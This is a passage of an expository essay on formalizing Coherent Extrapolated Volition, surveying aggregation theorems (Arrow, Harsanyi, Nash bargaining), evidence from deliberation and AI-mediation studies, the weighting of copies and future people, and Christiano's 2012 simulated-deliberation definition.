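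Cancellation also requires hatreds of similar size. If 90 people want to harm a minority of 10 with strength 0.5, and the minority resists with strength 1, the score is $45 - 10k$, which stays positive until $k$ reaches 4.5. Yudkowsky would probably answer that the 90 would lose their hatred if they knew more, or would disown it as Fred disowns his hatred of Steve. That may be true, but then extrapolation, not cancellation, would protect the minority.

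Agreement doesn't guarantee a good result. Yudkowsky worries that only 20% of people might turn out to care about niceness. The other 80% might then vote for a rule that lets anyone do whatever they like with their computing power, including creating and torturing innocent minds, because they would lose nothing by it. He treats this as a real possibility.

A measure that includes strength makes this outcome less likely than a simple vote does. If the 80 want the rule with strength 0.1 and the 20 oppose it with strength 0.9, the totals are 8 and 18, and the rule fails even at $k = 1$. Arbital makes a similar argument about animals. Once a superintelligence could provide for people, most of them probably wouldn't gain much from hurting animals, so a small group strongly opposed to it should be able to prevent it. But if the majority cared enough about being free to hurt animals, the minority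 would lose.

### Searching for agreement without forcing it

When asked how the AI would force individual wishes to cohere, Yudkowsky answered that it wouldn't. The engineering goal is to find out what humanity wants, and humanity may not want anything coherent. An AI that found this and then calculated something else would no longer serve the project's purpose.

He did think that the programmers could try more than one plausible definition of "want" to see whether any produced agreement. He set five conditions:

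- The search looks for coherence and nothing else.
- It covers only a small set of definitions.
- It accepts a definition that works well enough and doesn't look for the one that yields the most agreement.
- No definition in the set creates agreement where there isn't any.
- A Last Judge looks at the answer and checks that it makes sense.

The fourth condition excludes tricks such as replacing everyone's views with the average, which would produce perfect agreement that didn't come from people's own wishes.

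The second and third conditions guard against finding agreement by luck. If each definition has a 5% chance of showing agreement that is only an artefact of the method, trying two independent definitions gives about a 10% chance of at least one false success, and trying a hundred gives a chance of more than 99%. Arbital similarly warns that if a project made a dozen attempts, the one that passed would probably be the first whose remaining flaws were all hidden.

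Yudkowsky's fallback rule varies only the distance and tries two orders of evaluation. Distance is continuous, so the rule could still involve many tests. An AI that tried 50 distances in both orders would test 100 definitions. These definitions would not be independent, so the risk of a false success would be lower than in the example above, but a formal version would still have to fix the distances in advance.

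Yudkowsky later became less willing to accept a completely negative answer. Arbital says the AI should ignore the places where wishes don't cohere, but if they cohere nowhere, the programmers have probably chosen a silly way to construe volition. It seems implausible to him that there is no way to help a large group of people, when one could at least give the starving ones a pizza they like. The pizza example does suggest that total failure would be surprising. But if the programmers treat every negative answer as a mistake in the definition, they will keep searching until they get a positive one, which the five conditions were meant to prevent.

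### The case against convergence

Yudkowsky's first reason shows that extrapolation would remove some disagreements, but it doesn't show that few would remain. People who agree on all the facts may still weigh liberty against equality differently, or want exclusive control of the same holy site.

Extrapolation can also create disagreements. Two villagers might both support a new road, one because she thinks it will bring visitors and the other because he thinks it will keep them away. They agree only because one of them is mistaken, and that one would oppose the road after learning what it will do. The essay doesn't address how often agreement depends on a mistake like this, which is an empirical question.

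Hearing the same arguments need not bring people's views closer together either. Suppose two of Nora's neighbours share her habit of moving halfway towards any figure within 50 points of their view and ignoring the rest. One would give 30% of his spare income to strangers and the other 70%. Both hear arguments for giving 90% and for giving 10%. The first neighbour ignores the 90% argument and moves to 20%. The second ignores the 10% argument and moves to 80%. The gap between them grows from 40 points to 60, whichever argument they hear first.

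Growing up farther together might close such gaps, since people who live together influence each other. But some of that influence is conformity. If everyone gradually adopted the most common view, people would cohere around whatever the majority happened to believe at the start. Yudkowsky allows that extrapolated humanity might judge some social forces not worth extrapolating, and gives trash-talk television as an example. A definition would then need to distinguish persuasion from social pressure, which is at least as hard as distinguishing arguments from spiral patterns that hack the brain.

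Yudkowsky doesn't expect complete agreement. On Arbital he says it is unlikely that all humans embody the same implicit moral questions, so two people may reasonably expect their extrapolated volitions to disagree. He needs enough agreement for the AI to do something useful, such as preventing extinction. Agreement on preventing extinction is much more plausible than agreement on how to live, since people with very different aims all need to be alive to pursue them.

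People can agree on a sentence but disagree about which outcomes satisfy it. Nearly everyone might want humanity to survive, but some would count a world in which everyone lives as a computer program as survival, and others would count it as extinction. A formal objective scores worlds, so people have to agree about the worlds themselves.

### Evidence from deliberation

Researchers can't run CEV's extrapolation, but they can test whether people who learn more and talk to each other end up agreeing more. James Fishkin of Stanford University developed *deliberative polling*, in which organizers survey a representative group, give it balanced information and time for discussion, and then survey it again. The newspaper column *Can deliberation save democracy?* (Bzdek, 2026) describes one such poll, called America in One Room. In September 2019, it brought 523 Americans to Dallas, where they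 read briefing materials vetted by experts from both parties, talked in moderated small groups and questioned panels of policy experts.

The participants considered 26 proposals on which the parties were sharply divided. Republicans and Democrats moved closer together on 22 of them, and 19 of the shifts were statistically significant. Republican support for making undocumented immigrants return to their home countries fell from 79% to 40%. Democratic support for a government bond for every newborn child fell from 62% to 21%. Much of the change seems to have come from learning facts. Republicans learned that undocumented immigrants pay significant taxes and have low crime rates, and Democrats learned how much the bonds would cost.

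This is good evidence for the "knew more" part of Yudkowsky's argument. But two parties can move closer together while members of the same party come to agree less with each other. When 79% of Republicans supported the immigration proposal, two Republicans chosen at random had a 33% chance of disagreeing about it. When support fell to 40%, which moved Republicans closer to the other party, the chance rose to 48%.

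AI systems can also correct factual mistakes. *Dialogues on Democracy* (Hopkins, Costello and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of fraud in the 2020 US election. An AI discussed each person's own claims with them and checked the facts. This lowered their confidence in the claims relative to that of people who had an unrelated conversation or only read that the claims were wrong. Arguments tailored to people's values worked no better than tailored information. The experiments concerned a question of fact, so they provide little evidence about whether people's values would converge.

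In the best-known study of AI mediation, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) built the "Habermas Machine", named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, and tested it with 5,734 participants. Members of a small group each write a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts many possible group statements, and another predicts how each member would rank them. The system then simulates an election and shows the group the winning statement. The members criticize it, and the system repeats the process to produce a revised statement. Each question takes about 15 minutes.

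Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators, and their own views often moved towards a shared position. Views didn't converge in this way when people exchanged them without a mediator. The researchers repeated the study with a representative sample of UK residents. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) report in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* that different groups in that study shifted in the same direction only on certain topics.

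People's approval of the group statements is weak evidence that their wishes cohere. The machine generates many candidates and picks the one it predicts will do best, so it searches for maximum agreement, which Yudkowsky's third condition forbids. The shifts in people's own views are better evidence, but they also depended on the mediator.

Better conversations don't always change anyone's mind. *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse* (Argyle, Bail and colleagues, 2023) reports a trial in which an AI assistant suggested messages to one person in a divisive online political conversation. The other person rated the conversation more highly, and both became more willing to let their opponents speak, but their policy positions stayed the same. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Revel, 2026) reports an experiment that assigned 1,173 Americans to 391 small groups.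 People who first thought the issue through with a chatbot had discussions about 0.31 standard deviations better than those of people who did no such preparation. They justified their arguments more fully and tried harder to build consensus. These are improvements in how people argue, which don't necessarily lead to agreement.

*Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments from November 2025 that measured agreement directly. The 879 participants worked in groups of three to divide a donation budget between charities. Each participant proposed a division, discussed it by text for five minutes and then proposed one again. Groups that agreed more had more say over a real donation of $7,200. In the larger experiment, with 675 people, only some of the discussions had an AI facilitator.

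The facilitators did not significantly increase consensus, possibly because the median group already scored 91 out of 100 after its first discussion, which left little room for improvement. But they did change where the money went. Groups with one type of facilitator gave the Global Fund for Women 5.5 percentage points less than groups without a facilitator. The transcripts suggest that the AI gave members' unusual proposals more weight by repeating and formalizing them.

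A facilitator can change what a group agrees on without changing how strongly its members agree. A formula like $K$, applied only to the wishes people end up with, would not detect that change. The extrapolation procedure resembles a facilitator because it chooses what people hear and in what form. A high coherence score therefore can't show that the procedure left the content of people's wishes unchanged.

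All these studies fall far short of the extrapolation that CEV calls for. The participants were American or British, and they mostly discussed particular policies. They learned some facts and heard some arguments, but they were not made more intelligent or given a better character. Even longer trials are short by CEV's standards. Demos' *Keeping the human in the (Waves) loop* describes one that brought together 41 residents of Camden, in London, for three online sessions on adult social care.

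A small convergence at the start also doesn't show how far people would eventually converge. Suppose two groups' average views are 40 points apart, 25 because of factual mistakes and 15 because of different values. A weekend of discussion that corrects half of the mistakes leaves them 27.5 points apart. Further discussion can narrow the gap to 15 points, but no further unless their values change too. If the whole 40-point gap came from mistakes, a weekend that corrected a little under a third of them would also leave the groups 27.5 points apart, but with enough time they would agree completely.

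## Aggregation: combining the wishes of many people

If people still value different things after extrapolation, a formal CEV needs a rule, the function $A$ in the schematic formula, that combines their wishes into one score. Economists and philosophers have studied such rules for more than two centuries, and two theorems from the 1950s limit what $A$ can be.

### Arrow's theorem

Suppose three people rank three options. The first ranks them A, B, C; the second B, C, A; and the third C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The Marquis de Condorcet described this cycle in 1785. A machine that followed the majority on each pair would find no best option.

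The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that the trouble goes well beyond majority voting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) lists five conditions that one might want from any rule that turns individual rankings into a collective one:

- *Unrestricted domain*: the rule works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- *Social ordering*: the rule always produces a ranking from better to worse, perhaps with ties but never with a cycle.
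- *Weak Pareto*: if everyone strictly prefers one option to another, so does the collective ranking.
- *Nondictatorship*: there is no person whose strict preferences the collective ranking always follows.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives*: if nobody's ranking of two options against each other changes, their collective ranking doesn't change either, whatever people think of other options.

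No rule satisfies all five conditions when there are more than two options, so a formal CEV has to give up at least one. It can hardly give up weak Pareto, since it is supposed to act on what people agree on, or nondictatorship, since it is supposed to belong to everyone.

To drop unrestricted domain, CEV's programmers would need a reason to expect extrapolated wishes to follow a convenient pattern. CEV only has to work for the people who actually exist, but the programmers must choose a rule before knowing what those people would prefer, and Arrow imposed the condition for that situation. In one convenient pattern, the options lie along a line, like porridge from cold to hot, and everyone likes an option less the further it is from their favourite. With an odd number of people, majority voting then gives a proper ranking, with the middle person's favourite at the top. The Stanford Encyclopedia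 of Philosophy cites evidence that deliberation sometimes moves people's preferences towards this kind of structure. But possible futures for humanity differ in many ways, so it would be surprising if everyone's wishes lined up along one dimension.

Weakening the social-ordering condition doesn't help much. Allan Gibbard showed that if only strict preferences have to be transitive, and the other conditions hold, each member of some group has a veto. Under the unanimity rule, that group is everyone. A utility function always meets the full condition anyway, because it ranks outcomes by number, and numbers always form an ordering.

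That leaves independence, which is the most reasonable condition for CEV to drop. The condition keeps the rule from using information about other options, but that information can show how much someone cares. If Fred ranks fifty options between A and B, he may well care more about the difference than someone who ranks them next to each other. Arrow excluded strength of preference because he thought it made no sense to add one person's utility to another's. Amartya Sen later added people's utilities to the framework and found that this avoids the impossibility only if one can also compare them between people.

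Grades are a less demanding alternative. If everyone grades every option from "excellent" to "terrible", the rule can rank options by their median grade. With an odd number of people, this satisfies versions of all five conditions adapted to grades. But this method only works if people mean roughly the same thing by each grade. If one person's "terrible" could be another's "acceptable", a theorem much like Arrow's applies.

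### Harsanyi's weighted sum

John Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, reached a more positive result by considering choices between lotteries, which reveal the relative strength of one person's preferences. If someone likes A best and B least, and is indifferent between C and a lottery with a 60% chance of A and a 40% chance of B, then C lies 60% of the way from B to A on that person's scale.

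The philosopher Hilary Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, states the theorem for a fixed population and three conditions:

1. Each person's ranking of lotteries obeys the axioms of expected utility.
2. The collective ranking of lotteries obeys them too.
3. If everyone finds one lottery at least as good as another, so does the collective ranking. If someone also strictly prefers it, the collective ranking strictly prefers it.

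It follows that the collective utility of an outcome $x$ is a weighted sum of individual utilities,

$$U(x) = a_1u_1(x) + a_2u_2(x) + \dots + a_nu_n(x),$$

with every weight $a_i$ above zero, apart from a constant that makes no difference to the ranking.

To see why it has to be a sum, take two people. Outcome X gives each of them a utility of 0.5. A coin flip gives one of them 1 and the other 0. Both people expect 0.5 either way, so neither has a preference, and by the third condition the collective ranking can't have one either. If $f$ turns the two utilities into a collective score, then

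$$f(0.5,\,0.5) = \tfrac12 f(1,0) + \tfrac12 f(0,1).$$

The same must hold for every mixture of outcomes, and only a weighted sum plus a constant meets this condition. Multiplying the two utilities fails, for example, because it gives 0.25 for X but 0 for either result of the coin flip.

Some people will think X is better than the coin flip, because the coin flip is bound to leave someone with nothing. Greaves notes that anyone who values equality for its own sake has a principled reason to reject the third condition. A formal CEV could also reject it, but its AI would then sometimes choose a lottery that each person expects to be worse for themselves.

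The theorem doesn't determine the weights, since every set of positive weights satisfies its conditions. The units of $u_1$ are also arbitrary, as they were for Nora's utility functions. Multiplying $u_1$ by ten and dividing $a_1$ by ten leaves the collective ranking unchanged. For this reason, Mononen says in *Observable Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* that the weights can't be separated from the utilities. He shows that separating them is often possible outside expected utility theory, but that only helps if the preferences in question depart from expected utility in the right way. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2018) instead start by assuming a utilitarian ranking of outcomes without risk, and still get a weighted version of the utilitarian sum.

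Much of the debate about Harsanyi concerns whether utilities derived from lotteries measure well-being. Sen and the economist John Weymark argued that he hadn't shown that they do, and Greaves defends him. This dispute matters less for CEV, because CEV is about what people wish for. Greaves does agree with the critics that Harsanyi established at most a weighted form of utilitarianism.

In Harsanyi's second argument, an impartial observer ranks societies while facing an equal chance of being each person in them. Before these equal chances can give people equal weight, the observer has to decide whether being Fred with a diamond is better than being Steve with a house, and by how much. The first theorem lacked this comparison, and the observer has no obvious way to make it.

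### How much the weights matter

Suppose two extrapolated people have to share one outcome. Person 1 values options A, B and C at 1, 0 and 0.6, and person 2 values them at 0, 1 and 0.6. Give person 1 a weight of $w$ and person 2 a weight of $1-w$. The scores are then

$$U(A) = w, \qquad U(B) = 1-w, \qquad U(C) = 0.6w + 0.6(1-w) = 0.6.$$

A wins when $w$ is above 0.6, B wins when $w$ is below 0.4, and the compromise C wins in between.

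| Weight on person 1 | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.6 | B |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 | C |
| 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.6 | A |

Each option wins for some weights, so the definition rules out none of them until the weights are specified. With equal weights, C wins. Suppose we copy person 1 once and still give everyone, including the copy, equal weight. Two of the three people now have person 1's wishes, so $w$ rises from 1/2 to 2/3 and the winner changes from C to A, although nobody has changed their mind.

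Wei Dai's story *Hacking the CEV for Fun and Profit* (2010) describes an attempt to dominate CEV by copying one person. In 2045, the Singularity Institute is a week away from running CEV. Dr. Evil can't build a competing AI in time, but he can scan his brain and run it as a program. If CEV gives all humans equal weight and counts uploaded minds as human, a trillion copies of him would leave everyone else with less than 1% of the total weight. He only has storage for a few hundred uploads, but a trillion nearly identical files compress to little more than the size of one. He gives each copy a unique experience in case CEV doesn't count exact duplicates.

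An obvious defence is to fix the list of people at a date before anyone could copy minds, such as the year 2000. A commenter on Dai's post asks why that date is fairer than 1900, since choosing 2000 favours the groups that had the most children in between. The choice of date isn't neutral, but any reasonable date would still stop Dr. Evil.

Another commenter suggests counting all the humans who could have existed. Dai replies that this requires a way to pick out human minds from all possible minds. If "human" means close enough to some prototype, whoever picks the prototype controls the result. If the prototype is the average of existing humans, Dr. Evil can shift the average with his copies.

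Similar minds could also share a vote, so that person 1 and the copy would have half a vote each. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, take a related approach to training language models on people's comparisons between answers. They show that adding near-duplicate answers can distort what a standard method learns, and they correct this by giving less weight to answers that resemble others. The same correction would be harder to defend for people, because a million villagers who independently arrive at the same way of life would lose most of their votes for agreeing. A definition would have to use history to distinguish the villagers from a million copies, because their wishes could be identical.

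### Fixing the weights

Yudkowsky wanted everyone to count equally. He imagines al-Qaeda programmers who are writing a superintelligence and are sincerely afraid of getting it wrong. They wouldn't accept advice to adopt his values, but they might accept advice to extrapolate the wishes of everyone in the world, so he follows that advice himself. He also dislikes giving more weight to wise and kind people. He says that if the programmers wrote the criteria for wisdom, they would be taking over the world by proxy. He thinks it would be better to extrapolate what everyone would want if they were wiser.

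This is a good argument for not favouring anyone, but "equal weights" has no definite meaning until people's utilities have a common unit. In the example, doubling all of person 2's utilities doesn't change that person's preferences, but with equal weights B now scores 1, C 0.9 and A 0.5, so B wins.

*Range normalization* sets each person's worst option to 0 and best to 1. The example already has this form, so equal weights select C. *Variance normalization* instead scales each person's utilities so that their average squared distance from their mean is the same for everyone. The example already meets this condition too, because both people use the same three numbers.

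Neither method requires directly measuring how strongly anyone feels, but both depend on the list of options. Suppose we add a fourth option, D, which person 2 values at 0 and person 1 at −4. Range normalization now compresses person 1's values for A, B and C to 1, 0.8 and 0.92, while person 2's remain 0, 1 and 0.6. The sums are 1 for A, 1.8 for B and 1.52 for C, so B wins. Person 1 loses the compromise, C, because the list includes an option that person 1 would hate and nobody would choose. This violates Arrow's independence condition. Dropping that condition seemed reasonable in general, but it has an unattractive consequence here.

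Range normalization has a serious problem when used for CEV, because the options are whole worlds, including terrible ones. If some people can imagine far worse worlds than others can, it gives less weight to those people's preferences between ordinary worlds. It also gives a person who cares only about the flavour of ice cream the same range as someone who could be tortured. And it can't be applied to a person who has no worst world.

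Variance normalization is less sensitive to a single extreme, but its result depends on how many options of each kind there are. Adding a near-duplicate of A to the list of three raises person 1's share of the weight from 0.5 to about 0.509. For an infinite set of worlds, the definition would need a probability distribution over them to calculate the variance.

Recent work on aligning language models faces a similar problem. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) ask how well a model trained on many people's comparisons serves those people on average. They assume that people choose the better of two answers more reliably when the difference in utility is larger, and they compare the best achievable average utility with each training method's worst-case result. Standard methods that fit one reward function to everyone can do much worse than a method that looks for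 a policy no other policy would beat in a vote. This is evidence that a training method can contain an implicit aggregation rule. But averaging different people's utilities already assumes a common scale, so the result can't supply one for CEV.

### Bargaining

Bargaining theory avoids the need for a common scale by asking what people would agree to. It needs a *disagreement point* instead, which specifies what each person gets if there is no agreement. John Nash proposed in 1950 that the parties should choose the outcome with the largest product of gains over that point:

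$$(u_1 - d_1)(u_2 - d_2).$$

If both people get 0 without an agreement, A and B have a product of 0 and C has a product of 0.36, so C wins. Doubling person 2's utilities doubles every product, so C still wins. In 1975, Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed giving each party the same fraction of their maximum possible gain. This also selects C, where both people get 60%.

The disagreement point strongly affects the outcome. Suppose person 1 could get 0.5 alone, while person 2 would still get 0. If the parties can agree on lotteries, Nash's rule now selects a 62.5% chance of C and a 37.5% chance of A. Person 1's expected utility rises from 0.6 to 0.75, and person 2's falls from 0.6 to 0.375. People get a better deal if they would do well without an agreement, or if they can make the others do badly without one.

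If CEV combines people's wishes through bargaining, the result depends on the disagreement point, which is what each person gets if no agreement is reached. People with a better fallback get more. That may describe real negotiations accurately, but CEV is supposed to find out what humanity wants, and it is doubtful that power should count for so much. If the disagreement point is the world as it is today, rich people start with an advantage. If it is what would happen without the AI, the definition relies on a forecast that may include a worse AI built by someone else. If it is an equal division of resources, someone has to define the resources and justify starting from equality.

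In *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, Oesterheld combines the two approaches in a theory of cooperation between distant agents who can't communicate. He proposes that they all maximize one weighted sum of their utility functions, with weights that give each agent the same gains from compromise. Applied to CEV, this would remove the need to choose the weights directly, but it would require a baseline for measuring each person's gains and a way to compare gains between people.

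Bargaining rules also respond differently to copies. If everyone's disagreement utility is 0, copying person 1 once changes Nash's product to $u_1^2u_2$. The best lottery then gives a one in six chance of A and otherwise C. This is a smaller change than switching to A, but the chance of A approaches certainty as the number of copies grows. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule still selects C however many copies there are, because C gives everyone, copies included, 60% of their maximum.

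The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule ignores extra copies of a person, but it can also give a lone dissenter as much weight as everyone else combined. Suppose 999 people want X, one person wants Y, and everyone gets nothing if they fail to agree. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives X and Y a 50% chance each, while Nash's rule gives Y one chance in a thousand. Maximising an equally weighted sum of utilities selects X for certain if everyone's stake is the same size. A rule that uses only utilities can't ignore extra copies without also ignoring how many separate people share a wish.

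### When people disagree about facts

Harsanyi's theorem assumes that everyone assigns the same probabilities to the outcomes of a lottery. Without this assumption, unanimous agreement can be misleading.

Ann and Ben can split a farm, which gives each a utility of 0.6, or bet it on whether it rains tomorrow. The winner gets a utility of 1 and the loser gets 0. Ann, who wins if it rains, thinks the chance of rain is 90%. Ben thinks it is 10%. Each expects 0.9 from the bet, so both prefer it to the split. But an AI that gives them equal weight and uses a single probability $p$ for rain scores the bet at $0.5p + 0.5(1-p) = 0.5$ and the split at 0.6. It therefore chooses the split for every value of $p$, even though Ann and Ben both prefer the bet.

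Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser (1979) proved that a rule that combines people's probabilities separately from their utilities can't always respect unanimous preferences unless it takes its probabilities from one person. Philippe Mongin (1995) proved that when people's beliefs and values differ enough, a collective that maximizes expected utility either can't respect unanimous preferences or can do so only by making one person a dictator.

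Andrew Critch (2017), in *Toward Negotiable Reinforcement Learning*, kept unanimity and let the weights change. He showed that if a machine serves two people with different beliefs, a policy they couldn't both improve on must shift weight towards whoever better predicts what the machine observes. In the example, Ann and Ben start with equal weights, and Ann thinks rain is nine times as likely as Ben does. If it rains, her weight becomes 0.9 and his 0.1. Giving her the whole farm then scores 0.9 and splitting it scores 0.6, so the machine gives her the farm, in effect carrying out their bet.

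This arrangement makes sense for two parties who have to be persuaded to share a machine, since each expects to gain from it. It is much less attractive as an account of what people want, because Ben loses the farm for having been wrong about the weather. CEV would first correct his belief, as it does Fred's belief about the diamond. Greaves mentions a similar argument by Mongin and Claude d'Aspremont that people's empirical beliefs don't deserve the same deference as their tastes. Once Ann and Ben both learn that the chance of rain is 50%, each expects only 0.5 from the bet, and they agree to split the farm.

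"Knew more" therefore removes the problem where people differ only because they have different information, but people can still reach different conclusions from the same evidence. Suppose some evidence favours a claim by 100 to 1. Someone who started at even odds is now 99% sure of it, while someone who started at 1,000 to 1 against gives it only a 9% chance. The definition could replace everyone's probabilities with the AI's, which would restore the conditions of Harsanyi's theorem. But it would then override people who had made no logical error and missed no fact.

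A formal definition also has to distinguish beliefs from values before it can correct anyone's beliefs. Two people may disagree about whether a computer simulation of a mind can suffer. If this is a factual disagreement, the AI's answer replaces both of theirs. If it is partly a disagreement about what to care about, both views should count in the sum.

### Extrapolating people separately or together

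A definition could extrapolate each person alone and then combine the results. This keeps extrapolation ($E$) separate from aggregation ($A$), so anyone can see what each person contributed. The 2004 text instead describes people who have "grown up farther together", so some of the combining happens during extrapolation, as people persuade each other and come to care about each other's wishes.

In the example with three options, suppose that after talking, each person's utility is 80% their own original utility and 20% the other person's. Person 1 now values A, B and C at 0.8, 0.2 and 0.6, and person 2 values them at 0.2, 0.8 and 0.6. The compromise C now wins for any $w$ between 1/3 and 2/3. Before they talked, it won only for $w$ between 0.4 and 0.6. The final weights matter less as each person adopts more of the other's concerns.

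Extrapolating people together still gives them weights, though. Suppose person 1 is more persuasive and keeps their original wishes, while person 2 comes to give 60% of their concern to those wishes. With equal final weights, A scores 0.8, C scores 0.6 and B scores 0.2. The result is the same as extrapolating them separately and giving person 1 a weight of 0.8. That weight comes from who talked to whom and how persuasive they were, so it doesn't appear in the definition. Extrapolating people together is closer to how human values develop, but it makes unequal influence much harder to notice. It wouldn't stop Dr. Evil either, since a trillion copies of him would also do most of the talking.

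Yudkowsky was willing to go further and stop tracking individuals. He writes that the AI would try to extrapolate the volition of a population, which might be more predictable than that of any one person. He guesses that it should look for an action that is good enough across the range of likely results for "the extrapolated statistical aggregate of humankind". Individual volitions might or might not enter the calculation as something like votes, and he concedes that the result may not match any individual's best decision. There may then be no separate $u_1$ to $u_n$ to combine in a weighted sum, and someone would have to define the statistical aggregate directly.

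### Starting with a collective procedure

Yudkowsky starts with a collective procedure because, if that were a mistake, people could later switch to individual procedures, but they could not switch from individual procedures to a collective one. He says he would start with individuals if the reverse were true.

The argument that a collective start keeps options open is weaker for minorities than for majorities. Yudkowsky worries that if 80% of extrapolated humanity formed one coherent group and 20% another, the 80% might vote to disenfranchise the 20%, or to make sure that they also grew up selfish. He calls this "a real possibility". Such a vote would be as hard to reverse as a mistake in an individual procedure, because the people who wanted to reverse it would no longer have a say.

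He still refuses to rule the possibility out in advance. An AI can't find out which rights are inalienable without asking people, and if most extrapolated people don't recognize a right, writing it in imposes a minority's view on them. The remaining protection is the Last Judge, who can stop the process but can't change its direction.

Christian Rovner, who discussed the proposal with Yudkowsky, didn't think this answered the objection. He was worried that CEV could coerce particular people, and he wanted a minority's idea of rights to have power only over the minority themselves, not over everyone else. Yudkowsky replied that this already describes an individual procedure, and that choosing it for everyone would impose libertarianism on humankind. He conceded that if libertarianism is correct, he is wrong to design a first procedure that allows coercion, even given his argument about reversibility.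 But he had once been a strict libertarian and was no longer sure that libertarianism was correct.

His uncertainty is a fair reason not to build libertarianism in permanently. It doesn't show that a collective procedure is the neutral choice, since such a procedure exposes libertarians to coercion from the start. Requiring a larger majority before anyone loses their vote would reduce the risk, but the programmers would have to choose how large, and the same requirement could protect a bad rule from repeal.

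The programmers also can't simply add a private sphere to an aggregation rule. In 1970, Sen proved that even very limited individual rights can conflict with unanimous preferences. His example involves one copy of a scandalous book, a prude and a less inhibited neighbour. The prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let his neighbour read it. The neighbour would most like the prude to read it, but would rather read it himself than have nobody read it. If each man decides about his own reading, "nobody reads it" beats "the prude reads it", and "the neighbour reads it" beats "nobody reads it". But both men prefer the prude reading it to the neighbour reading it, which completes a cycle.

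Extrapolation might remove the cycle by making both men less interested in each other's reading. If it doesn't, a formal CEV must sometimes override either a right or a unanimous wish, and it needs a rule for deciding which.

### Who counts

The sum also needs a list of people. Arbital proposes including infants, but a six-month-old has no view about how to run the world. The extrapolation therefore has to model the child growing up, and the resulting adult's wishes will depend on who does the raising. If the AI models each child growing up in its own family, parents with five children gain something like five extra votes for their way of life. If it models them all in some common environment, whoever designs that environment gains the influence instead.

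People with severe brain damage or Alzheimer's disease raise a similar problem, because their extrapolated selves might not want what others would call a recovery. Yudkowsky suggests that humanity might eventually define a range of acceptable starting minds and require minds outside that range to grow into it first, as a six-year-old has to grow up before deciding where to go next. That could be sensible, but the first procedure must already include these people in some way before humanity can make that decision.

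Yudkowsky's proposal doesn't include animals among those whose wishes are combined, but they can still affect the result through people who care about them. In a weighted sum, this influence can be large. If 100 people each care about a particular panda one fiftieth as much as they care about themselves, the panda's welfare has a weight of 2 in the total, while the welfare of a person nobody else cares about has a weight of 1. Hatred lowers a weight in the same way. Ignoring people's wishes about others would fix the imbalance, but it would also exclude the panda's welfare and most of human morality.

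Future people are the hardest to include. Yudkowsky acknowledges that there may be trillions of them, and that their lives matter far more in total than those of the six billion people alive when he wrote. But he thinks that at least some key decisions rightly belong to people alive now, who "carry the seed complexity" from which the future grows. There is also a technical reason to exclude future people. Which of them will exist depends on what the AI does, so an AI that had to satisfy them could create many people who were easy to satisfy.

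Harsanyi's theorem assumes a fixed population, so it gives no guidance on comparing populations of different sizes. Compare a world of 10 people with a utility of 0.8 each to a world of 100 people with 0.1 each. The second has a higher total utility, 10 against 8, but a lower average. A definition that lists only present people can be written without choosing between totals and averages. The choice then depends on the extrapolated wishes of those people, most of whom will not live to see the result.

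## Simulated deliberation: Christiano's 2012 definition

A formal definition could also leave most of CEV's open choices, including the one between total and average utility, to one simulated person with plenty of time. Paul Christiano published such a definition on his blog, *Ordinary Ideas*, on 21 April 2012. *Formalizing value extrapolation*, his post introducing it to LessWrong, summarizes the idea as taking an emulation of a human, putting it in a hypothetical environment with powerful resources, and adopting whatever values it eventually decides on.

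Yudkowsky left policy questions to extrapolated humanity because he expected to get some of them wrong. Christiano delegated much more, and his reason was lack of time. He thought that people threatened by catastrophe should concentrate on avoiding death and leave as much of the philosophy as they can to someone "on a more relaxed schedule".

### From a recorded brain to a number

The definition needs a person and a computer. To pick out the person, say Fred, researchers collect detailed brain-imaging data $D$ and define Fred as the shortest program that explains it:

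$$H = \text{the shortest program that reproduces } D.$$

No general method could find this program, but the formula still refers to one in particular, given a rule for breaking ties.

The computer is an idealized machine $M$ with unlimited time and memory. Christiano says that the mathematical definition of a Turing machine would do, as would a formal specification of the programming language Python running with unlimited memory. Whatever Fred types goes to $M$, and whatever $M$ displays goes back to Fred. If $x_t$ is the display at step $t$ and $y_t$ is what Fred types in response, then

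$$y_t = H(x_1, \dots, x_t), \qquad x_{t+1} = M(y_1, \dots, y_t).$$

This continues until Fred submits a final answer, a single number $u$. The AI's goal is to make $u$ as large as possible.

That goal makes sense if Fred's answer depends on what the AI does, even though $u$ is a fixed mathematical quantity, like the thousandth digit of π. Suppose Fred finishes by writing a program that contains the AI's own code and simulates the AI in a model of the real world. The program's output, which becomes the value of $u$, is 1 if the AI behaves as Fred has decided it should and 0 otherwise. Christiano had in mind an AI that uses *updateless decision theory*, which means it chooses as if it were deciding what its program does everywhere that program runs, including inside Fred's calculation. By choosing what to reward, Fred could control the AI in detail and even encourage it to replace itself with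 a different sort of agent.

One commenter on *Formalizing value extrapolation* doubted that a self-contained calculation could do this, because Fred never observes the real world. A possible answer is that Fred can reward a policy, a rule for what the AI should do given each thing it might observe, and the AI then makes the observations. Fred would still have to anticipate the kinds of world the AI might be in.

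Fred could also accidentally start a program that never ends and hang the computer before he has submitted anything. Giving $u$ a default value of 0 in that case would keep the definition exact but leave the AI without guidance. Christiano suggests stopping ordinary programs after, say, a million years. This limit can't be permanent, because he wants Fred eventually to be able to run calculations of any length. A commenter proposed giving $M$ an instruction that reports whether a program will ever stop, which a definition can include even though no real computer could have it.

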